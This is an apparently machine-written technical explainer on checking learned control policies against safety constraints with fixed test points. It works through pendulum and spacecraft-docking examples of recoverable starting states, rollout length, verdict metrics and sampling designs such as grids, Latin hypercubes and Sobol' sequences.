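# Fixed Test Points for Checking Learned Control Policies Against Safety Constraints

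## What test points are and what they are used to decide

A learned control policy is a program, usually a neural network, trained to choose a system's next action from what the system observes. Its rules aren't written by hand, so engineers can't look them up to find out whether the policy will, for example, keep a spacecraft under its speed limit. Instead, they usually run the policy in simulation from a list of starting conditions and count the runs in which it breaks a limit. If they use the same list for every policy they evaluate, the starting conditions on it are test points. Engineers use the results to rank policies, estimate failure rates and, with less justification, declare a policy safe.

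### From a state to a safety margin

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with future actions, determines its future behaviour. For a pendulum balancing upright on a motorised hinge, the state consists of its angle θ from the vertical and its angular velocity ω. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained policies to keep such a pendulum within 1 radian (about 57 degrees) of upright.

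A policy maps observations to actions, and the observation can differ from the state. The pendulum policies, for example, received cos θ, sin θ and ω, which together contain the same information as θ and ω.

An initial condition is the full state of the system and its surroundings at the moment a run begins. In a docking problem from *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026), for example, the point where the spacecraft must arrive is on a new random bearing in every episode. The initial condition has to include this bearing, because the same spacecraft starting at the same place can have an easy approach or a long detour depending on the bearing.

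A rollout is one run from an initial condition to the end of the episode. At each step, the simulator gives the policy an observation, applies the policy's action and computes the next state. Each pendulum step lasts 0.05 seconds and a full episode has 200 steps, so a full rollout lasts ten seconds.

A safety constraint is a condition on the state, written as a function φ that must stay at or above zero. For the pendulum, φ = 1 − |θ|. The safety margin of a rollout is the lowest value that φ reaches along the way. Write x0 for the initial condition, x(t) for the state at time t when the policy starts from x0, and T for the end of the episode. Then

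m(x0) = min φ(x(t)) over 0 ≤ t ≤ T

and a negative m(x0) is a violation. Take the simplest possible policy, one that never switches the motor on. From x0 = (0, 0), exactly upright and still, the simulated pendulum stays where it is and m(x0) = 1. From x0 = (0.8, 0), still but leaning by 0.8 radians, it falls past 1 radian on the fourth step, with θ at about 1.08, and m(x0) = −0.08. One policy, two starts, opposite verdicts.

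A test point is an x0 that the evaluator fixes in advance and runs every policy under evaluation from. Each policy π has a margin m_π(x0) at that point, so N test points give each policy a list of N margins. The test's results are all computed from these lists.

The margin covers only the time up to T. If T is ten seconds, a pendulum that is slowly tipping over at that moment still has a positive margin. Also, m(x0) is a single number only if the policy and the simulator are both deterministic. Many training methods produce a policy that outputs a mean and a variance for each action and then draws the action at random. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, removed that randomness in their tests by always taking the mean. Without such a step, one rollout gives only one sample of the margin at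 x0.

### The docking task

In the larger running example, an active spacecraft, the deputy, has to dock with a passive one, the chief, which orbits the Earth. Positions are relative to the chief, in a frame that turns with its orbit, where r is the distance outward from the Earth, s is the distance ahead along the orbit, and w is the distance out of the orbital plane. The papers call these x, y and z, but here x is the state. The state has six numbers, three for position and three for velocity.

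The equations of motion are the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, a linear approximation that holds while the two craft are close together compared with their distance from the Earth. In the continuous-time form that Dunlap and colleagues give, with dots for rates of change, they read

r̈ = 3n²r + 2nṡ + F_r/M

s̈ = −2nṙ + F_s/M

ẅ = −n²w + F_w/M

Here M is the deputy's mass, 12 kg, and F_r, F_s and F_w are the thruster forces, each between −1 and 1 newton. The constant n = 0.001027 radians per second is the chief's orbital rate, equal to one orbit in about 102 minutes. The 3n²r term pushes the deputy further up if it is above the chief and further down if it is below. The −n²w term pulls it back towards the orbital plane, and the two terms in 2n come from the frame's rotation. All of these terms are weak compared with the thrusters. At 150 m the outward push is about 0.0005 m/s², while one thruster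 axis at full force gives 0.083 m/s².

Hamilton and colleagues, whose docking task this is, instead write the dynamics as a matrix that takes the state at one step to the state at the next. That matrix is the continuous one plus the identity, which makes it a forward Euler step of one second, so the new position is the old position plus one second of the old velocity. Jain and Linares give the same construction for a general step length and use ten seconds. The one-second approximation introduces little error here. It leaves out the distance that the craft gains by accelerating within each second, and over a run these omissions add up to about half a second multiplied by the change in velocity, or 0.25 m for a deputy that has gone from rest to 0.5 m/s. However, a simulator that uses the one-step matrix as a set of rates of change will produce wrong results. The ablation study also gives the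 thrust range in the wrong units, m/s², since its equations divide by the mass and the figure must therefore be a force.

The deputy starts at rest, between 100 and 150 m from the chief. It docks if it comes within 20 m at no more than 0.2 m/s. Entering that zone any faster counts as a crash, and the episode also fails if the deputy strays beyond 200 m or uses up its 1,000 steps. On the way in it must obey a speed limit that rises with distance. With d for the distance to the chief in metres and v for the speed in metres per second,

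φ(x) = 0.2 + 0.002054·d − v

so the deputy may do 0.51 m/s at 150 m, 0.41 at 100 m and 0.24 at 20 m. The slope is 2n, and according to *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (2024) the limit's values follow from the ellipses that a craft traces around the chief without burning fuel. The link is easy to check. A deputy coasting on such an ellipse within the orbital plane moves fastest where it is closest, and its speed there is exactly 2n times its distance. A slope of 2n is therefore just steep enough to leave these parking orbits legal, with the constant 0.2 m/s to spare.

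Hamilton and colleagues also cap velocity at 10 m/s along each axis. Within 200 m, the distance-dependent limit is at most 0.61 m/s, so a vehicle would violate it long before reaching the cap. One constraint function is therefore enough for the docking example.

A policy can keep the limit and still fail the task. For example, a deputy that crosses the 20 m line at 0.22 m/s has a positive margin but has crashed. Policies also often complete the task while breaking the constraints. In the two-dimensional version of the task, Hamilton and colleagues trained one group of agents behind a run time assurance filter, a program that replaces an action when it would lead to a violation, and then ran them without it. The agents docked in 83 percent of runs, which would look fairly good in a table of success rates alone, but they broke the constraints on an average of 155 steps per run, in runs that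 averaged 230 steps.

The docking task differs between papers, which matters when comparing their violation rates. The task in *Investigating the Impact of Choice* has a docking radius of 10 m and lets the deputy go out to 800 m. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) uses the same mass and orbit but omits the out-of-plane direction. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) uses a speed limit with a slope of 4n, which allows 0.82 m/s at 150 m. A rollout that reaches 0.6 m/s at that distance satisfies this limit but violates the one given above.

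### Three questions for the same rollouts

Once the margins are in a table, people tend to ask it three things.

- Which of two policies is safer? This needs a paired comparison, in which both policies run from the same starts and the evaluator compares their margins point by point.
- How often does a policy violate the constraint? This needs starts drawn at random from a stated evaluation distribution (the probabilities with which the possible starts come up), and enough of them to put a useful range around the observed rate.
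- Does the policy violate the constraint from any start in a region? A single violating start settles the matter if the answer is yes, while a no needs an argument that covers every start in the region, including all those that nobody ran.

The comparison uses the differences m_A(x0) − m_B(x0). The rate is the probability that m(x0) < 0 when x0 is drawn from the distribution. The last question is whether any x0 in the region has m(x0) < 0. A policy can do well on two of these and badly on the third.

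In the pendulum experiments by Hamilton and colleagues, the simulator drew each start at random, with θ between −0.8 and 0.8 radians and ω between −1 and 1 radian per second. It ended an episode at the first violation, so a clean run, one with no violation, lasts 200 steps. Ten agents, trained with the same algorithm but different random seeds, each had 100 final runs. For one group that trained behind the filter and then ran without it, Hamilton and colleagues report a mean length of 199.807 steps with a standard deviation of 6.1001. Over 1,000 runs, those two figures are possible only if 999 runs were clean and one ended at step 7, about a third of a second in.

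The violation rate is then one in a thousand across all ten policies, and one in a hundred for the agent that failed. The failed run proves that at least one start in the box leads to a violation for that agent. The other nine agents had 100 clean runs each, which doesn't rule out a violation from an untested start. Agents trained without any filter had no violations in the same test, but one failure against none is very weak evidence that their training method is safer. The starts were random, so the agent that failed may simply have been given a harder one.

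In practice, too, a controller can pass every sampled test and still not be certified safe across a whole region. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, ran a controller for a simulated car 1,000 times and saw no unsafe behaviour. They then applied reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the system can reach from a whole set of starts. They could not certify the controller, because the computed set touched the unsafe region after three time steps. Changing the controller's action in 39 small cells of its state space was enough to certify it. The sampled runs almost never visited several of those cells. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the cells held rare failures that the sampling had missed or whether the computed set was larger than the true one. In either case, the 1,000 runs help estimate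 how often the controller behaves unsafely, but they could not have certified it.

A single acceptance rule can combine all three questions, so its conclusion must be worded carefully. Jain and Linares score each docking policy on 128 starts held out from training. The spacecraft may not enter a sphere of 5 m around the chief, and "minimum clearance" is the safety margin in metres. A policy passes if it docks from at least 80 percent of the starts, never enters the sphere and has a minimum clearance of zero or more. The passing policy with the lowest score is selected. The score compares policies, and the docking percentage estimates a rate. The zero-violation condition establishes only that the margins for these 128 starts are non-negative, though a reader who sees only the phrase "zero violations" could easily take it as a guarantee for the whole region. Jain and Linares do not claim more,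 and they describe their optional safety filter, which corrects the policy's thrust commands during a rollout, as a soft assurance with no guarantee.

### Why the starts stay the same

The docking equations show why the starts are fixed, even without a learned policy. The policy that never fires a thruster is again the example, here with three starts, all at rest and 150 m from the chief.

The deputy stays put if it starts 150 m ahead of the chief along the orbit, because every term in the equations is zero there. Its margin is 0.51 m/s. If it starts 150 m out of the orbital plane, it falls slowly towards the chief, and after 1,000 seconds it is 78 m away and moving at 0.13 m/s, with a margin of 0.23 m/s. If it starts 150 m above the chief, it drifts outward and crosses the 200 m boundary after about 460 seconds, with a margin of 0.38 m/s. Someone who tested this policy from the first position,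 then renamed it and tested it from the second, would report that the new policy had less than half the safety margin of the old one, even though the two are identical.

The difference between two policies' margins reflects both the policies and their starts, unless the policies begin from the same start. Drawing new random starts for each policy would average out the differences between starts, but it takes many more runs to detect the same difference between policies, and it doesn't help if the two policies' starts come from different ranges.

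That last mistake happens in published work. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning (methods meant to keep an agent within its constraints while it learns) from the original source code, they found cases in which the initial conditions had been altered only for the safe agents, so the ordinary agents used for comparison had to learn the task from a wider range of starts. They also found other faults, such as tuning the favoured method's settings while leaving its rival's at the defaults. Once they corrected for all of these, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared. They do not report how much of this was due to the altered starts alone.

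A fixed list also prevents whoever is training the policy from making the test easier. In Jain and Linares's set-up, a language model repeatedly proposes changes to the training script until the score is good enough or the budget runs out. The model can edit only a short block of training settings, which doesn't include the dynamics or evaluation code, so it cannot improve a policy's score by giving it easier starting points.

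## Setting the region, the constraint and the verdict

Before choosing any test points, the evaluator has to decide which region of starting states the test covers, how long a rollout lasts, what ends it early and what counts as a violation. These choices can determine the result before any policy is run, since nearly every policy passes if the region contains only easy starts, and all of them fail if it contains only starts from which no policy can avoid a violation.

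### Recoverable states

For many systems, the evaluation region should be smaller than the set of all states that satisfy the constraint, φ(x) ≥ 0, because from some of those states no policy can avoid a later violation. For example, a car moving at 20 m/s towards a wall 20 m away satisfies the constraint because it hasn't hit anything yet. But if its brakes can decelerate it by at most 8 m/s², it needs at least 25 m to stop, so no driver can prevent the crash.

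Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, call such states inevitably unsafe. They trained simulated robots to avoid obstacles. Of the policies they compared, those whose constraint used only the distance to the obstacle had the worst safety record. The only method with no violations used a constraint that also included how fast the distance was shrinking, and it tuned the constraint's weights during training.

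A state is recoverable if at least one sequence of allowed actions keeps every constraint satisfied from then on. This can be written with the safety margin. Let M(x0) be the highest margin that any policy could achieve from x0, with no end to the rollout:

M(x0) = max over all π of m_π(x0)

The start is recoverable if M(x0) ≥ 0. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition with the sign reversed. It measures harm, which is positive during a violation, and looks for the policy with the lowest peak harm.

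Control theory describes the recoverable states using control invariant sets. A set C is control invariant if, for every state x in C, some allowed action u takes the system to a next state f(x, u) that is also in C. *Stabilization with Closed-loop DOA Enlargement* (2019) credits this definition to Blanchini's work of 1999. If every state in C also satisfies the constraint, every state in C is recoverable, because the controller can always choose an action that keeps the system in C. Any union of control invariant sets is also control invariant, so there is a largest one within the constraint. *Convex computation of the maximum controlled invariant set for polynomial control systems* (2013) describes it as the set of initial states from which allowed inputs can keep the system inside the constraint set forever, which makes it the set of recoverable states. Other authors call this set the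 viability kernel or the feasible set.

The next state must be in the same set C. Hamilton and colleagues print a weaker definition, in which the next state only has to satisfy the constraint. Their pendulum simulator shows the difference. From 0.8 radians and 5 radians per second, full opposing torque gives an angle of 0.964 radians after one step, which is within the limit of 1 radian, so this start meets the weaker definition. After two steps the angle is 1.047 radians, and no other torque would have kept it within the limit. The filter they built for the pendulum is stricter than their printed definition because it simulates up to 100 steps ahead.

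If the system faces disturbances, such as gusts of wind, the chosen action must keep the state in C under any of them. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) uses this condition. Stronger disturbances can only shrink the recoverable set, so the evaluator must state which disturbances the region accounts for.

### What unrecoverable starts do to a test

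Every policy violates the constraint from an unrecoverable start. In a paired comparison, both policies fail, so the pass-or-fail result doesn't indicate which is safer. An estimate of the violation rate that includes such starts counts failures that no policy could have avoided.

Zhang and colleagues give a case in which the size of this effect is easy to check. A point mass moves along a line with an acceleration of at most 1 in either direction, and must keep its position p between −1 and 1. They drew the starting position and velocity v uniformly between −1 and 1. Stopping takes a distance of at least v²/2, so a mass moving outwards cannot stay within the limits if |p| + v²/2 is more than 1. That condition covers one twelfth of the starting square, or about 341 of 4,096 starts, and Zhang and colleagues counted 350. Even a perfect controller would therefore violate the constraint in about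 8.5 percent of episodes, and a reader who saw only that rate might reject it.

For the recoverable starts, they reported the share of runs without a violation, which was 100 percent for their method. For the unrecoverable starts, they reported how far the mass overshot the limit. Full braking gives an average overshoot of 0.15, the lowest possible, and their method matched it. A controller trained behind a filter that ignored the acceleration limit averaged 1.35. Every policy violates the limit from an unrecoverable start, but the size of the overshoot can still distinguish policies, which matters if a smaller violation is less harmful.

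For most systems, nobody has a formula for the recoverable set. A simple way to screen starts is to run a backup controller from each one. This controller is designed only to keep the system safe. If the system stays within the constraint and ends in a set known to be control invariant, the start is recoverable. If the backup controller fails, a better controller may still be able to recover from that start. For example, the backup controller that Hamilton and colleagues use for the pendulum applies a torque proportional to the angle. In continuous time, it can recover a pendulum at 0.8 radians moving outwards at up to about 2.5 radians per second, whereas full torque can recover one moving at up to about 3.65 radians per second.

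Zhang and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid robot that is pushed and must stay out of a protected area. They had neither a formula nor a proven backup, so they set aside the starts from which every method they tried had failed, without calling them impossible. This is a reasonable fallback, but the group depends on which methods were compared, and adding a better one could shrink it.

A test can also be impossible to pass because the task conflicts with the constraint. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) include a flight path that runs outside the constraints in *safe-control-gym*, a set of simulated control problems, and call the task of following it "impossible". A quadrotor can fly safely there only by leaving the path. The evaluator has to say beforehand that the constraint comes first, or a policy that leaves the path to stay safe will look like a bad one.

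### The pendulum's starting box

The pendulum's starts reach 0.8 radians and 1 radian per second, inside a limit of 1 radian. Hamilton and colleagues print that limit as 46 degrees, but 1 radian is 57.3 degrees, and 46 is roughly what the 0.8 radians of the starting angle comes to. With u for the motor torque, between −15 and 15, the angular acceleration is

α = 15 sin θ + 3u

At the limit, gravity pulls outwards at 15 sin 1 = 12.6 rad/s², while full torque pushes back at 45. The motor is much stronger than gravity, so the only danger is having too little room to stop.

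The hardest start in the box is the corner where the pendulum leans by 0.8 radians and moves outwards at 1 radian per second. Full opposing torque gives an acceleration of 10.8 − 45 = −34.2 rad/s². The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which is 1/68.5, or about 0.015 radians. The pendulum therefore stops near 0.815 radians, after using less than a tenth of the 0.2 radians available.

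To find the fastest recoverable speed at 0.8 radians, set the kinetic energy equal to the work that full torque can do before the limit:

½ω² = ∫ (45 − 15 sin θ) dθ from 0.8 to 1 = 6.65

This gives an ω of about 3.65 radians per second, more than three and a half times the fastest start in the box. Repeating the calculation at every angle gives the whole recoverable set. The box covers roughly a tenth of that set's area and leaves out nearly all the starts that would test whether a policy can brake hard.

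These figures are for continuous time. The simulator uses steps of 0.05 seconds, and in each step it updates the speed first, then uses the new speed to update the angle. From the corner start, full torque changes the speed from 1 to −0.71 and the angle from 0.8 to 0.764 in one step, so the simulated pendulum turns back without passing 0.8. A torque of about −10.3 would bring the speed to zero at the end of the step, with the angle still at 0.8, and a torque of −3.6 would then hold the pendulum there. The same method works from every start in the box, so the box is itself a control invariant set in the simulator.

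Every starting state in the box is therefore recoverable, so any failure from one is due to the policy, including the one failed run in a thousand in the pendulum experiments.

Near the edge of the recoverable set, however, the simulator overstates the speed from which a controller can recover. At 0.8 radians, its limit is about 4.5 radians per second, while the continuous limit is 3.65. The gap comes from the order of the updates, which makes each step's braking take effect as if it had happened at the start of the step. From 0.8 radians and 4 radians per second, the simulated pendulum under full torque peaks at 0.946 radians, a safety margin of 0.054. The continuous pendulum reaches about 1.04 radians even then. An evaluator who wants hard starts should either calculate the edge from the continuous equations or use a smaller step, since a step of 0.005 seconds lowers the simulator's limit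 to about 3.7 radians per second.

Hamilton and colleagues chose starts well inside the limit to leave enough time to intervene, which is sensible for training. For evaluation, the right starting region depends on the claim being tested. Their region is fine if the pendulum always starts near upright and nothing ever pushes it, but if something can knock it, the region needs to include starts such as 0.8 radians at 2, 3 and 3.5 radians per second.

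### The docking starts

Every docking start is at rest, so φ begins at the full speed limit for that distance, between 0.405 and 0.508 m/s.

In the docking task, unlike the pendulum task, the deputy can stay within the speed limit from any state that satisfies it. When the deputy approaches at 0.5 m/s, the limit falls by about 0.001 m/s each second. Orbital effects within 200 m add less than another 0.001 m/s each second to the braking needed, and one thruster at full force can slow the deputy by 0.083 m/s each second. The evaluator could therefore place starts right up to the limit without including an impossible one.

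The published region has no starting points near the speed limit. A deputy starting from rest needs about five or six seconds of full thrust along one axis to reach the limit, so the test catches policies that accelerate too hard. But a deputy gets near the limit only if the policy accelerates it there, so a cautious policy could pass every run without showing that it can slow a deputy that is already moving fast.

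To test this, the deputy could start 120 m ahead of the chief along the orbit, moving towards it at 0.44 m/s. The speed limit there is 0.4465 m/s, but it falls as the deputy gets closer, so a deputy that coasts will exceed it after about seven seconds. Staying within the limit takes roughly one percent of one thruster's force, so any competent policy should pass.

Whether such starts belong in the region depends on what happens before the policy takes over. If another controller always brings the deputy to a stop first, starts at rest are the right ones, and the test report should say so.

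### How long a rollout lasts and what ends it

A rollout that is too short can miss unrecoverable starts as well as bad policies. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) defines, for each k, the set of states that some controller can keep within the constraint for at least k steps. Each set lies inside the previous one, so increasing k can rule out more starts but never restore any.

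The episode length T should therefore be longer than the slowest failure takes to occur. For the pendulum near upright, an uncorrected lean multiplies by about 48 every second, so a lean of one hundred-millionth of a radian reaches the limit in about five seconds. Ten seconds is ample unless the policy slows the fall without stopping it. Docking is much slower. A rollout of 400 one-second steps would have missed the unpowered deputy that drifts out of bounds after about 460 seconds. One check that takes little compute is to run some of the starts for twice as long and see whether any verdict changes.

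Some events should stop the rollout before T. Hamilton and colleagues distinguish breaking a speed limit, which a vehicle can recover from by slowing down, from crashing, which it can't. A simple simulator may let the rollout continue after a crash, but what happens next has no counterpart in reality.

Suppose a deputy enters the 20 m docking zone at 0.4 m/s, which counts as a crash. If the rollout continued, full thrust would slow it to below 0.2 m/s in 2.4 seconds, within about 0.7 m, and the simulator would then record a successful docking. Continuing also distorts training, because the policy has to learn what to do after a crash as well as how to avoid one. In some of the earlier comparisons that Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate, only the ordinary agents had to learn both.

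Ending a run early changes what the other measures mean. The pendulum simulator stops at the first violation, so a run can have at most one violating step. The lowest margin in a run with a violation shows only how far past 1 radian the pendulum got in that step, which depends mostly on its speed at the crossing. A margin of −0.08 in one run and −0.02 in another doesn't mean that the first pendulum would have tipped further if the runs had continued.

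In docking, a speed violation doesn't end the run, so its size and duration are both meaningful. But a policy that crashes early has less time to accumulate violating steps than one that flies the whole approach, so a low count can be a sign of a bad policy. A table of results should always show how each run ended.

### Four verdicts on the same runs

There are several ways to turn the rollouts into a verdict. For example, two docking policies might each have ten runs. Policy A exceeds the speed limit by 0.01 m/s for 40 steps in every run. Policy B stays within the limit in nine runs but exceeds it for 100 steps in the tenth, by up to 0.15 m/s.

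| Verdict | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with any violation | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Violating steps in the worst run | 40 | 100 |
| Average violating steps, with a budget of 25 | 40, fails | 10, passes |
| Lowest margin | −0.01 m/s | −0.15 m/s |

A is better on two of the four and B on the other two. If the limit has some slack, A's frequent small excesses are harmless and B's one bad run is the problem. If any excess is unacceptable, neither policy passes, although B fails far less often.

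Such disagreements also occur in real results. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one method for a simulated four-legged robot exceeded its cost budget in 18 percent of episodes and another in 36 percent. The average excess over all episodes was the same for both, about 2.2, because the method that exceeded its budget half as often exceeded it by twice as much.

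Research on safe reinforcement learning has mostly constrained the average cost. The simulator assigns a cost to unsafe behavior, often 1 for each unsafe step, and the expected total per episode must stay below a limit. This is convenient for training because an algorithm can adjust a single penalty until the average meets the limit. But the constraint doesn't guarantee that any particular run stays below the limit, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out about its own constraint.

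In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robots to collect rewards among obstacles, with a limit of 10 percent on the share of unsafe steps. For one standard algorithm, they examined the predicted future cost from each state in a batch of training data. The average predicted cost met the constraint, but about half the states were over the limit.

This happens because taking risks earns reward, so the algorithm pushes the average cost up to the limit and holds it there. If the costs are spread evenly around that average, half of them are above the limit. The costs in that batch were estimates from a neural network, but the finished policies behaved similarly. On a task with a car-like robot, another standard algorithm averaged 9.8 percent unsafe steps, just inside the limit, but 47 of its 100 test episodes exceeded it.

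Their own method applies the constraint state by state and leaves out the states from which no policy could meet it. It exceeded the limit in 8 episodes instead of 47, but earned about a third less reward. The limit allows one unsafe step in ten, so many of the 92 episodes that passed might fail a constraint that must hold at every step.

The problem persists in more recent algorithms and tests. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, with a cost budget of 25 per episode and 100 episodes for each trained policy. The average cost of the worst ten episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average across all episodes. The exception was the CPO algorithm, which on one task averaged 19, within budget, while its worst ten episodes averaged 139.

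On another task, a method of their own had an average cost of 20 per episode overall and 204 over the worst tenth of episodes. Costs can't be negative, so the worst tenth can average at most ten times the overall figure, and here it reached that limit, apart from rounding. Nearly all the cost therefore came from one episode in ten, and a test with only a handful of starts could easily have missed those episodes.

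For a constraint that must hold throughout, the lowest margin is the best single number to keep from each rollout. Its sign shows whether the constraint was ever violated, and its size shows how close a run without violations came to failing. It doesn't show how long a violation lasted, so the number of violating steps should be recorded too.

The results also need to show whether the policy did its job, because doing nothing is often the easiest way to be safe. The unpowered deputy that stays parked ahead of the chief, for example, never loses any margin. Something similar happens with trained policies. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests, CPO met the average budget but had a return of only 2.9, while three of the other algorithms reached about 25 on the same task.

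## Choosing the points

A region usually contains infinitely many starts, and the evaluator can run a policy from only some of them. Which ones to pick depends on what the runs are for. Random draws, for instance, are good for estimating how often a policy violates the constraint but poor for finding out what happens in the corners of the region.

### Grids

A regular grid consists of every combination of k evenly spaced values of each variable. With n variables, that makes kⁿ points. For the pendulum, nine angles and nine angular velocities give 81 starts, enough to map the safety margin over its starting box. The docking state has six variables, so ten values of each give a million starts.

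A million test points is usually too many. A docking episode can last 1,000 steps, so a million episodes could need a billion actions from each policy. *Autonomous Six-Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Docking Maneuvers via Reinforcement Learning* (Oestreich, Linares and Gondhalekar, 2020) reports that its docking policy took about a millisecond to compute an action on a desktop PC. At that speed, a billion actions take more than eleven days, and comparing ten policies takes nearly four months. Running episodes in parallel shortens this, but each additional variable multiplies the work by ten.

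If every deputy starts at rest, only the three position variables remain, and ten values of each give 1,000 points. Otherwise, the evaluator can use fewer values per variable. Three values of each give 729 points in six dimensions, but neighbouring values are then half the range apart.

Even a grid of a million points can miss a simple failure. It contains only k different values of each variable, so a policy that fails only when one variable lies in a narrow band between two of those values will pass at every point. Many grid points also lie on the boundary of the region. If the grid has ten values of each of six variables, including the ends of the ranges, 74 percent of the points have at least one variable at its limit, so the percentage of violations on that grid mainly describes the edge of the region.

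### Independent random draws

The evaluator can instead draw each start separately from the evaluation distribution. The number of draws needed for a given precision doesn't depend on the number of variables. The share of violating runs is an unbiased estimate of the violation rate, and standard formulas give confidence bounds for that rate.

Random points cluster and leave gaps. With 100 draws, any given one percent of the region has a 37 percent chance of containing no starting point.

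In *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control*, Sayyed and Sinha (2026) combined a learned policy with a conventional feedback law to control a simulated F-18 fighter. They drew 1,000 starts uniformly over ranges of six variables: airspeed, angle of attack, sideslip and the three rotation rates. Even that many draws cover six variables thinly. The aircraft had to settle within two degrees of a 20-degree angle of attack, and most of the final errors were within half a degree. Sayyed and Sinha call this an empirical check over the tested range of starts, not a formal reachability analysis.

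They are right to be careful. If a start counts as near a corner when each of its six variables is in the top or bottom tenth of its range, a uniform draw lands near a corner with probability 0.2⁶, or 0.000064. A thousand draws contain 0.064 such starts on average, so there is about a 94 percent chance that the test contained none. The test also measured tracking error, not a safety margin, and it ran only the combined controller. Sayyed and Sinha compared that controller with the learned policy alone and the feedback law alone in separate simulations, so the 1,000-start test can't show which of the three is safest.

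### Latin hypercubes and Sobol' sequences

Latin hypercube sampling spreads random points evenly across the range of each variable. To choose N points, the evaluator divides each range into N equal intervals and places exactly one point in each interval. A program does this by shuffling the numbers 1 to N separately for each variable. The first point takes its intervals from the first number in each shuffled list, the second point from the second number, and so on. The program then picks a random value within each interval.

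With 100 points, the pendulum's angle takes 100 different values, one in each hundredth of its range, whereas a 10-by-10 grid has only ten. Testing at these points is therefore much more likely to catch a policy that fails in a narrow band of angles.

A Latin hypercube does not ensure good coverage of combinations of variables. Ten points in six dimensions occupy only ten of the million cells in a grid with ten intervals per variable. In an unlucky shuffle, the pendulum's angle and angular velocity rise together from point to point, so hardly any start has the pendulum leaning one way and moving the other. The method also barely raises the chance of testing the hardest cell in the pendulum's box, which has the largest lean and the fastest outward speed. A Latin hypercube of ten points has a 10 percent chance of including that cell, compared with 9.6 percent for ten independent draws.

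The evaluator also has to choose N in advance, because adding a few points later breaks the rule of one point per interval. Because the points aren't independent, the usual confidence formulas don't apply exactly.

Low-discrepancy sequences, of which Sobol's is the best known, are designed to spread the combinations evenly as well. Discrepancy measures unevenness. It is the largest difference between a box's share of the points and its share of the volume, among all boxes that have one corner at the lowest corner of the region.

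For a single variable, a simple way to keep this small is to write the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary and mirror their digits behind the binary point. The first seven values are 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 7/8, and each new value falls in one of the widest gaps left by the earlier ones. Sobol's sequence uses a different rearrangement of the binary digits for each variable.

In the pendulum's box, a common version of the sequence begins with these four starts, in radians and radians per second:

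(−0.8, −1), (0, 0), (0.4, −0.5), (−0.4, 0.5)

Each quarter of the box contains one of the four points, whereas a Latin hypercube of four points can leave two quarters empty. But the first start is one of the two hardest in the box, and the second is exactly upright and still, where a policy that never switches the motor on has a perfect margin. The usual remedy is to scramble the digits of the coordinates at random, which moves the points but keeps them evenly spread. Several independent scrambles also show how much an estimate varies. The points are most evenly spread when their number is a power of two, so 1,024 is a better choice than 1,000.

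In six dimensions, any design needs at least 64 points to put one start in every combination of upper and lower halves, and at least 4,096 if each dimension is divided into quarters instead. Evenly spread points are useful for mapping how the margin changes across a region or estimating its average. For estimating a violation rate, independent draws are usually better because their bounds are easier to calculate and defend.

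### What "uniform" leaves open

Hamilton and colleagues describe their docking starts as random, with the deputy between 100 and 150 m from the chief. That range fits more than one distribution. If the distance is uniform, 20 percent of the starts lie within 110 m, because that is 10 m out of 50. If the position is uniform over the volume between the two spheres, the share is

(110³ − 100³) / (150³ − 100³) = 331,000 / 2,375,000 = 13.9 percent

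since the outer layers of the shell contain more space. In the two-dimensional version of the task, a uniform spread over the area gives 16.8 percent.

This changes the measured violation rate. Suppose a policy breaks the speed limit from every start beyond 140 m and from no others. Its violation rate is 20 percent if the starts are uniform in distance and 26.6 percent if they are uniform in volume.

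To draw a distance d that is uniform over volume, take a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute

d = (100³ + u·(150³ − 100³))^(1/3)

Another way is to draw positions uniformly from a cube 300 m wide and keep only those in the shell, about 37 percent.

Directions need the same care. If a program draws the polar angle (the angle from a chosen axis) uniformly between 0 and 180 degrees, and then a uniform rotation about that axis, the starts crowd around the two poles, where the circles of constant polar angle are small. Eleven percent of the starts land within 10 degrees of a pole, although those two caps make up only 1.5 percent of the sphere. Drawing the cosine of the polar angle uniformly between −1 and 1 instead spreads the starts evenly, because equal steps in the cosine correspond to equal areas on the sphere.

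The crowding affects the docking results. If the poles lie directly above and below the chief, an unpowered deputy that starts at rest within 30 degrees of either pole always drifts past the 200 m boundary before the 1,000-second run ends. Drawing the polar angle uniformly puts 33 percent of the starts in these regions, while drawing its cosine uniformly puts 13 percent there, so the choice of variable more than doubles the number of these failures.

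The difference grows when the range of distances reaches almost to zero. In *SCoCaT*, Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues (2026) trained docking policies for a small satellite and for a laboratory platform that floats on air. Each episode began with the vehicle at rest at a "uniformly random position" between 0.01 and 4 m from the goal. They explain this phrase in an appendix. A speed limit of 0.05 m/s applies within 0.5 m of the goal. If distance were uniform, about 12 percent of episodes would start inside that zone, or about 123 in 1,000. For the satellite, which moves in three dimensions, sampling uniformly by volume would put only 0.2 percent of starts there, or about two in 1,000.

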